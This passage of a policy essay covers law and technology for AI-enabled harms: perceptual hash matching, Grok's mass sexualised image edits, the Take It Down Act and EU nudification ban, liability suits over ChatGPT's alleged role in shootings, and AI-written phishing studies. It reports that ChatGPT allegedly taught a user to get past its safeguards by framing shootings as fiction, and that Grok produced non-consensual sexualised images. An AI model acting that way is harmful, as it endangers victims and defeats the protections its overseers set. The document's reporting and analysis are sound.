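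Notice and takedown still depends on the victim finding each copy. Someone who has saved a picture can post it again in seconds, and the victim then has to search for it, look at it and report it again.

### Blocking copies automatically

Hash matching lets a company recognise a picture it has already removed. A hash is a short string of digits that software calculates from a file. Ordinary hashes change completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed. Microsoft introduced the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, works like this:

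1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards colour and fine detail.
2. It describes what is left as a mixture of wave-like patterns of light and dark, and measures the strength of 256 of the coarser patterns.
3. It writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a hash of 256 digits.
4. It compares this hash with those on a list of banned pictures and counts the digits that differ. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places. Facebook's suggested limit for a match is 31.

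Cropping or mirroring a picture can change its hash enough to escape detection. Allowing a larger difference between hashes would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches. A new picture's hash is not on the list of known images. Companies can share hashes without sharing the pictures. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, calculates the hash on the victim's own device, so she can ask several platforms to block a picture without sending it to anyone.

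The murders in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 showed how fast copies of a video can spread. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. By then someone had posted a link to a copy on another site.

Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, or about 17 a second. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these as users tried to upload them and removed the rest, up to 300,000, after they had gone online. Users had edited the video or filmed it playing on another screen, and Facebook eventually added more than 800 different versions to its list.

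Without automatic blocking, moderators would have had to handle all 1.5 million copies. At 30 seconds each, that would have taken 12,500 hours, or more than 1,500 eight-hour shifts, and people could have watched and saved each copy in the meantime. Prosecution was even slower, with Philip Arps, a local businessman who had sent the video to about 30 people, receiving a 21-month sentence three months later. Punishing him was reasonable, but no court system could have tried everyone who uploaded a copy that day.

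Hash matching has also helped the police find people who abuse children. In 2024 the American clearing house for reports of online child abuse received 20.5 million reports, most about users in other countries. In Britain, where many investigations begin with a report from a technology company, police in the early 2020s arrested about 800 suspects and protected about 1,200 children each month. These results are much better than those for adult intimate images, though the police also put far more effort into child abuse.

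In the United States, requiring these searches could make it harder to convict people who abuse children. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that searches because the government ordered it to may count as the government's agent. A defendant could then ask the court to exclude the evidence. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, warned of this danger in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, settled with a large pornography company that it accused of doing little to block child abuse material.

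### Grok in January 2026

AI image generators weaken hash matching because each picture they make is new. Until late 2025, most people who wanted a fake nude of someone they knew had to find a specialist app or learn to run a model on their own computer. Then Grok, the chatbot built into X, began editing other people's photographs in response to public messages such as "put her in a bikini". It posted the results publicly, often directly below the woman's own picture.

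In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), the New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest jumped after Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics reported a separate count in *Grok Generating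 Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin studied users' requests instead, The Guardian reported.

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
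| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Trinity College researcher | About 500 posts | Requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors | Nearly three-quarters |

The first three counts agree fairly well, given their different definitions. None of them shows how many of the people were real or had not consented. The campaign group counted pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its three million includes many that would be legal in most countries. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging ages from a picture adds uncertainty.

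On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with a direct link could still open the image.

X could reduce the number of new images much faster than anyone could remove existing ones. On 8 January it let only paying users request images from Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it said it would block all requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for pictures of people in bikinis, but it still produced pictures of them in leotards, and its separate app and website still made sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok would make sexualised pictures even when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's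 *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days and restored access after the company promised safeguards. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, and the European Commission began an investigation two weeks later. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service in the most serious cases. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, still contained no finding that X had broken the law on illegal images.

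Ofcom has made limited progress partly because British law deals mainly with what people encounter on a platform. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the investigation does not cover xAI and that the law limits Ofcom's power over images created by standalone chatbots. Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt properly with the risk of deepfakes spreading on its platform, but it had much less power over the app where users could make them in private.

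X made its broadest change within days of the first blocks and investigations, long before any regulator could have fined it. This suggests the threat of punishment can work quickly against a company with a reputation, revenue and users to lose. The women's complaints and the bad publicity probably also contributed. Pursuing the users one by one would have been much slower, even though many had made their requests in public.

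### The Take It Down Act

The United States had already passed a law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or realistic fakes. Publishing one can bring up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

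The Act also gives victims of intimate-image abuse something close to the takedown right that copyright owners have had since 1998. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A request is fairly simple. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a signature, the image's location, contact details and a short statement that the person shown did not consent.

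The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect, and in September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain if a platform hadn't responded within 48 hours. These steps suggest that the agency is paying attention, but they don't show how quickly platforms now respond.

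Two days is much better than three weeks without a response, but most of the damage may come sooner. The 1.5 million attempts to upload the Christchurch video took one day. The duty to remove identical copies may also not cover a picture that someone has slightly cropped. In Britain, Ofcom has proposed hash matching for intimate images as well as child abuse material, and Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

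The Act would have applied to only part of the Grok episode. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures fall outside it. The criminal offence applies to publishing a picture or threatening to publish it, not to making one. It is also unclear who counts as the publisher when a user asks for a picture and the company's chatbot posts it.

Section 230 protects companies from liability for information that somebody else provides, so it may not protect an AI company whose model helps create an abusive image. The law's two main sponsors have said that it should not cover AI-generated material, but the courts have not settled the question.

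### The European ban on nudification tools

The European Union has gone further by banning AI tools that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Many general image models can also make such pictures, so the law needed a way to separate banned tools from ordinary ones.

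The ban uses two tests, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make abusive material. It also may not offer a system that, without significant technical modification, makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the system has reasonable safeguards to prevent this. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or learns about.

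| Product | How the ban appears to apply |
|---|---|
| App sold to undress people in photographs without their consent | Banned because of its purpose |
| General image model that readily produces such pictures and has no adequate safeguards | Banned until the company adds them |
| General image model with good safeguards that a few users get round | Allowed if the company corrects the weaknesses it learns about |
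| Model that makes such pictures only after someone substantially alters it | Original version allowed; offering the altered version for this purpose banned |

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators' explanation of the law, gives examples of safeguards a company could use, such as cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering requests and finished pictures. The company's measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably make abusive images less likely, but they don't have to prevent every misuse. A tool made for consensual nude pictures must have a reliable way to collect the subject's consent.

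The ban covers pictures of adults only if they are realistic and show intimate parts or sexual acts. Cartoons, medical images made with consent and most swimwear pictures remain legal. This protects shops whose apps let customers try on clothes, but it also excludes many of the images counted in January. X's promise to refuse bikini pictures of real people was stricter than the new law.

The ban also covers users who set out to make the prohibited material, but the AI Act generally exempts personal, non-professional use. A man who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a colleague for his own amusement is therefore more likely to fall under national criminal law, if a suitable offence exists. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such deepfakes by June 2027.

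The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small businesses face the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app with a turnover of €1 million would risk no more than €70,000, and its owner might be anonymous or live outside the European Union. The fine is therefore a much more effective threat against xAI than against the small businesses that specialise in nudification.

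The European Commission supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms, which should include Grok on X. National authorities supervise most small apps, and 81 members of the European Parliament warned in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### Over-removal and free speech

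The judges in Zeran's case predicted that platforms facing liability would remove lawful posts to be safe. The Take It Down Act gives platforms good reason to do so. If a platform thinks a request has a one-in-ten chance of being valid, and refusing a valid request would certainly bring a $50,000 penalty, then refusing this one has an expected cost of $5,000. A single post earns the platform a few cents. The Act also protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith and, unlike copyright law, gives the person who posted it no formal way to object.

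President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. A request to remove ordinary criticism would be invalid, but a hurried moderator might comply anyway. Sex educators, artists and adult performers are more likely to have lawful pictures removed, since theirs look most like the banned ones. Congress could reduce wrongful removals by letting users appeal them and penalizing people who repeatedly file false requests.

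For most intimate pictures, though, wrongly taking one down does less harm than wrongly leaving it up. A platform can restore a lawful photograph after an appeal, but it can't retrieve a fake nude from everyone who has saved it. The case for quick removal is weaker for footage of public events. In 2017 YouTube's automatic systems removed thousands of videos of the Syrian war, some of which investigators wanted as evidence of war crimes.

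People can also lose more than a post when platforms make errors. In 2021 Google's software flagged a photograph a father had taken of his young son for a doctor. Police cleared the father, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and family pictures. Platforms that use software to predict whether a new picture is abusive should therefore provide human review and a proper appeal.

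Restrictions on the generator raise a different problem because they can prevent people from making lawful pictures. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it in 2026. Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, condemns nudification apps and Grok's conduct but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The European ban is less open to this objection because it requires only reasonable safeguards for general models and defines the banned pictures narrowly. An American court reviewing a similar law would still have to consider the First Amendment, which may give even offensive fakes some protection.

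The burden on lawful users looks small if the block is narrow. In the Trinity College sample, a rule that refused every request would have stopped about three abusive requests for each request of any other kind, a far better ratio than the filter in the first section's example. The sample may not have been representative, and a block on all image editing would burden lawful users far more. But few people need a chatbot to undress a real person in a photograph, and those who do can use a service that checks consent.

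### Blocking the generator when other models are available

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open image model, remove its safeguards and make fake nudes in private. Blocking Grok does not stop them. Offenders who trade child abuse images have often preferred open models because no company sees what they do, so police still have to find these offenders by other means.

Yet these models already existed in December 2025, when Grok was posting about 35,000 images of all kinds a day. The number rose fourteenfold after a famous account advertised an easy way to alter photographs, then fell when X restricted the feature. Most people who used it evidently wanted something quick, free and public. Some may have moved to private tools, where nobody could count their images, but a fake that stays on one man's computer usually does less harm than one posted below a woman's photograph, where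 all her followers can see it.

The older specialist sites were much smaller. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, Conger and colleagues report. The comparison with Grok is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but the gap is large enough to suggest that convenience matters a great deal. The forum closed in 2025 after a company stopped providing it with an essential service.

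Easy-to-use apps built on altered open models have similar weaknesses, because they need hosting, payment services and advertising from companies that can refuse to supply them. Marsh warns in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post there that invited readers to see their neighbours without clothes. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had attracted 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025 ten of them had closed or become unavailable in California. New sites can replace them, but each has to find suppliers and customers again.

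## Suing the makers and carriers of products that others misuse

San Francisco sued people who ran websites built for abuse. More often, a company sells an ordinary product and a customer commits a crime with it. The criminal may be dead, penniless or impossible to find, so the victim sues the company instead. Allowing such suits falls between punishing the misuser and licensing the product, because the company can sell without permission but may have to pay for the harm its customers do.

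The main argument for these suits is that makers and carriers can prevent some harms more easily than the victims can. A chemical dealer can ask an unfamiliar customer what a drum of acid is for, while the customer's future victims can do nothing to protect themselves. A dealer who expects to pay damages will ask even if no regulation requires it. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise think AI policy works better when lawmakers identify who is best placed to prevent a harm.

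Suppliers who are held liable for misuse may withdraw products that do more good than harm. Suppose that each year a product earns its maker 5 million in profit, gives lawful users 50 million of value beyond what they pay, and causes 10 million of harm through misuse. Society is 45 million better off with the product. But a maker that had to pay for all the harm would lose 5 million, and would stop selling unless it could raise prices or reduce the misuse.

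In 2018, Congress removed part of online platforms' immunity for advertisements promoting prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days of the vote, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its American personals section, including the pages for ordinary dating. The federal auditor GAO later found that prosecutors had used the criminal offence created by the same law in only one case by March 2021.

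### Knowing about the misuse is not enough

In five leading cases since 1984, the US Supreme Court has considered when a company is liable for its customers' illegal acts, and the companies won four of them.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some owners copied films and programmes without permission. The Court borrowed a test from patent law, under which a seller is not liable if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax passed because many people recorded programmes only to watch them later, which the Court considered lawful. The vote was five to four, so the studios came close to severely restricting a product that later made them a lot of money from films on cassette.

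Grokster distributed software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The software had lawful uses, but people mainly used it to copy music and films, and the company had sought out former users of Napster, a similar service that had lost in court. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company that takes active steps to encourage copyright infringement is liable for it, even if its product also has lawful uses. In the opinion, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs*, the Court acknowledged that when very many people infringe, suing the distributor may be the only practical way to enforce the law.

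*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub, where an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people on New Year's night in 2017. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims sue anyone who aids a terrorist attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies had known for years that the group used their sites, and their software recommended its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously found this insufficient, because the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably taken part in the wrongdoing. They had treated the group much like any other user, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used the sites to plan the attack.

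Mexico's suit against American gun makers faced an extra obstacle, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Congress passed it in 2005 in response to a spate of litigation against gun companies (Obermeier, Faucette and Nolette, 2025, *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico's Gun Lawsuit*). The Act bars most suits against these companies over crimes that other people commit with guns. One exception allows suits against a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico therefore had to argue that the makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it could have argued that they were careless.

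The Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice just by failing to make independent shops obey the law, in an opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. It complained that they should have controlled dealers more tightly, but inaction rarely counts as aiding a crime unless the person already had a duty to act.

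TLB's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit but Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that gun makers can still lose. In 2022 the insurers of Remington, which made the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting, agreed to pay the families $73 million. The families had argued that Remington's advertising broke a Connecticut law on unfair trade practices.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, went furthest in establishing that knowing about misuse does not by itself make a company liable. Record companies had repeatedly told Cox, an internet provider, which accounts were being used to download music illegally, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A provider is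 liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

Two of the nine justices agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. They warned that internet providers would now have little reason to disconnect repeat offenders. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson also criticise the reasoning, especially its treatment of "intent", but on balance they welcome the decision as a fairly workable standard. The decision protects lawful users, because disconnecting an account can cut off a whole family over one teenager's downloads.

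In an older case, *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a mail-order company's conviction for conspiracy because the company had done more than know about a buyer's crime. It had sold a country doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than any honest practice could use, and the size of the orders showed that he was a criminal. The company had also encouraged him to buy more by offering bulk discounts.

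### Chatbots that help with a crime

A general chatbot easily passes the *Sony* test, since most people use it for homework, code and letters. *Cox* also helps the chatbot's developer in copyright cases. An app advertised for undressing women in photographs looks much more like the software in *Grokster*.

A chatbot composes an answer to a particular person, often after that person has explained what the answer is for, whereas Cox's internet service carried whatever customers sent. The chatbot's developer has also trained it to refuse some requests. These differences make it easier to argue that the developer contributed to the crime, and harder for the developer to claim the immunity that platforms have for other people's words.

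The Supreme Court cases also leave much state law untouched. They interpret federal law on copyright, terrorism and guns, and most of them concern whether the company was in effect an accomplice. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a careless failure to meet it and a resulting harm, but not proof that the company wanted a crime to happen. Unlike gun makers, AI developers have no special statute protecting them against such claims.

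The main dispute is therefore over duty. American law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. New York's highest court used this principle in 2001 to reject a negligent-marketing claim against gun makers, before Congress gave gun makers legal protection. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court ruled that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to take steps to protect the intended victim.

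OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces several suits that test these limits. Two concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. In one, the company told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, has also had to answer a free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A wounded survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

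A suit reported in November alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to murder him and escape punishment (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). If that is true, the chatbot contributed to the motive as well as the method. The claim is then closer to an ordinary complaint about a defective product than to one about a criminal misusing a sound product.

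The largest group of cases concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Seven suits against OpenAI from victims' families were already before a federal court in California when 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, joined them in September, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). The province has since filed its own suit there, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

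OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It has also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It filed that motion some weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's special duty to warn.

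The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, which will be harder to prove after *Taamneh*. This claim will depend heavily on the chat logs. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

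Both accounts could be true. Hundreds of refusals are good evidence that the company didn't want to help her. But they don't excuse a harmful answer if a court finds that the company owed a duty of care, and they suggest it had plenty of warning. The families would still have to show that the answers, or the failure to call the police, affected what happened.

### Can damages make AI developers careful?

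Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the most ambitious case for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers know more than any regulator about their own models, so Weil would make them pay for the risks they create and let them find the cheapest precautions. He would treat building the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless.

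Ordinary damages cannot cover a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, an expected cost of $1 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of a related accident costing $20 million. If courts would add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer would face the full $1 billion expected cost before release, because it would have a one-in-ten chance of paying the extra sum.

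This would need large changes to American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will seldom be constitutional. The award in the example is 500 times. Somebody would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A developer without $10 billion would again be judgment-proof, so Weil also wants compulsory insurance.

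Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that liability and insurance can do so much. They draw on the example of hacking, where people once expected insurers to make companies safer by charging careless ones more. Insurers had too little data to tell which precautions worked, and the technology kept changing. Lawsuits made the shortage of data worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found in an earlier study that lawyers managing the response to a breach often told investigators not to write a report, in case the victims' lawyers obtained it.

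Liability also covers only part of the harm. Courts are much more willing to award damages for an injury than for purely financial losses spread over many people. Insurers can refuse to cover a risk instead of monitoring how policyholders manage it, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is stronger than Weil's when the misuse is deliberate. Weil's method depends on smaller accidents that victims can trace to a developer, but a competent criminal tries to leave no trace. Even when the police catch the criminal, the developer can argue that the same help was available in a library. Lawsuits can still encourage a company like OpenAI to take easy precautions, such as acting on a warning from its own staff. OpenAI can afford to pay damages, its logs record what ChatGPT wrote,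 and courts know how to value a death.

### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the shooting, and the company banned it without telling the police (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). She had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and considered alerting the police. It says the activity did not meet its threshold for a report, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Seek Your Sounds.

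According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs allege that about a dozen of the company's employees disagreed, saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the Canadian police. The newer complaints allege that the investigations team recommended a report and that the global affairs team, which handles politics and public relations, overruled it (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). No court has yet tested these claims.

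The ban did little, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting. The company then contacted the police. But the province says OpenAI staff met provincial officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention the account.

Later that February, OpenAI told the Canadian government it had loosened its criteria so staff could report a user even if the user had not named a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the June account under the new rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter that spring. In September, the province's premier, David Eby, accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

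On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all the chat logs secret, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed redactions of material such as instructions on making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, the American law restricting disclosure of people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Even services the Act covers may choose to tell the police about a life-threatening emergency.

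### Should companies have to report their users?

American online services must report the child abuse images they find. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. Since 2024 it has required companies that host users' material to tell the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear how far this requirement covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

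A report might have been especially useful in Tumbler Ridge because the police already knew the household. Officers had visited several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning that someone living there was describing gun violence would have meant more to them than to OpenAI. It might still have achieved nothing, as happened when the Japanese police were warned about Aum.

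Most people who write about killing never kill anyone. Some are novelists, and others are frightened by their own thoughts. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 will attack someone this year after discussing it in their chats. A system that caught 80 of them and wrongly reported one user in 100,000 would send the police the names of about 10,000 innocent people, or 125 for each attacker it caught. Police forces around the world could probably handle that many. If the system wrongly reported one user in 1,000, they would receive a million names, too many to pick out the 80 attackers.

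OpenAI says it avoids reporting users to the police too readily because a police visit can be distressing. A visit can also be dangerous, since armed officers sometimes shoot people in a mental-health crisis. And a company can report its users only if it reads what they write, so a broad duty to report would expose many private conversations about illness, marriage and money.

People may also stop confiding in a service that could report them. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states with and without a mandatory duty to warn for therapists and found that the duty increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have kept quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. Comparisons between states are weak evidence, as they are for gun laws, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives. Chatbot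 users can also leave more easily than patients. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked ChatGPT's newer versions and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

If a company had to report only the threats it knew about, it could avoid the duty by monitoring less, but liability for everything it should have noticed would give it a strong reason to scan every conversation and report anything doubtful. A better rule would require a report when trained staff have read the conversation and concluded that the threat is credible, and would protect the company from lawsuits over honest mistakes. It would also need a minimum standard of monitoring, so that companies could not avoid reporting by employing no reviewers.

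If the plaintiffs are right about what happened, that rule would have sent Van Rootselaar's name to the police in June 2025. But lawsuits reveal only the accounts whose owners went on to kill. Legislators deciding where to set the threshold would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's staff argued over and closed without any violence following, and nobody outside the company knows that number.

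## Fraud with AI-written messages and cloned voices

Banks can refund victims of fraud, whereas no court can restore what the Tumbler Ridge families lost. The average British card fraud in 2025 cost £158, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, and banks refund almost all of these losses. Even so, punishment after the event may not be enough, because British banks recorded 4.06 million cases of fraud that year, far more than the police could investigate, and many of the offenders live abroad. Some losses are also ruinous. The average investment scam took about £15,000, and victims got back less than half of the money.

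### What AI changes

Phishing means sending fake messages to trick people into clicking a harmful link, revealing a password or sending money. Fraudsters once had to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and researching each target by hand. Bad grammar also gave away many of their messages. A language model can write fluently in dozens of languages and research each target.

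Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well AI-written phishing emails work. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent a different kind of phishing email to each of four randomly assigned groups. Researching and writing a personalised email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did the same work for about four cents.

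*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. The software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found, chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. It used small open models running on a single graphics card, and each email cost about three cents.

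| Email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

The first study's finding that AI did as well as human experts is weaker than it looks, because each group had only about 25 people and the experts sent everyone in their group the same email about a research project. In the German study, a security researcher wrote to each target individually and did more than twice as well as the AI.

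The German study concludes that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but it compares different groups of staff. Only those with a public profile received the tailored emails, and most of the generic emails went to those without one. Among staff with a public profile, about 6% clicked on generic emails, so personalisation multiplied their click rate by somewhat less than two.

Cost matters more than the click rate. The researcher needed seven minutes per email, which costs $3.50 at $30 an hour, or about $14 for each person who clicked. The AI cost about 30 cents per click. A fraudster could probably do better today, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing and both studies used models far weaker than those available in late 2026.

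In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that contained different amounts of information about their jobs. With each extra level of detail, the odds that people said they would click rose 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

AI can also imitate a voice from a short recording. Researchers at Berkeley reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

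The best-documented fraud of this kind happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

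Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public footage, so the people on screen gave orders but did not hold a real conversation. Software can now change a face or voice during a live call, which removes that weakness. But calling the finance chief on a known number would have exposed the fraud no matter how good the fake was.

### Losses, reports and prosecutions

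Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

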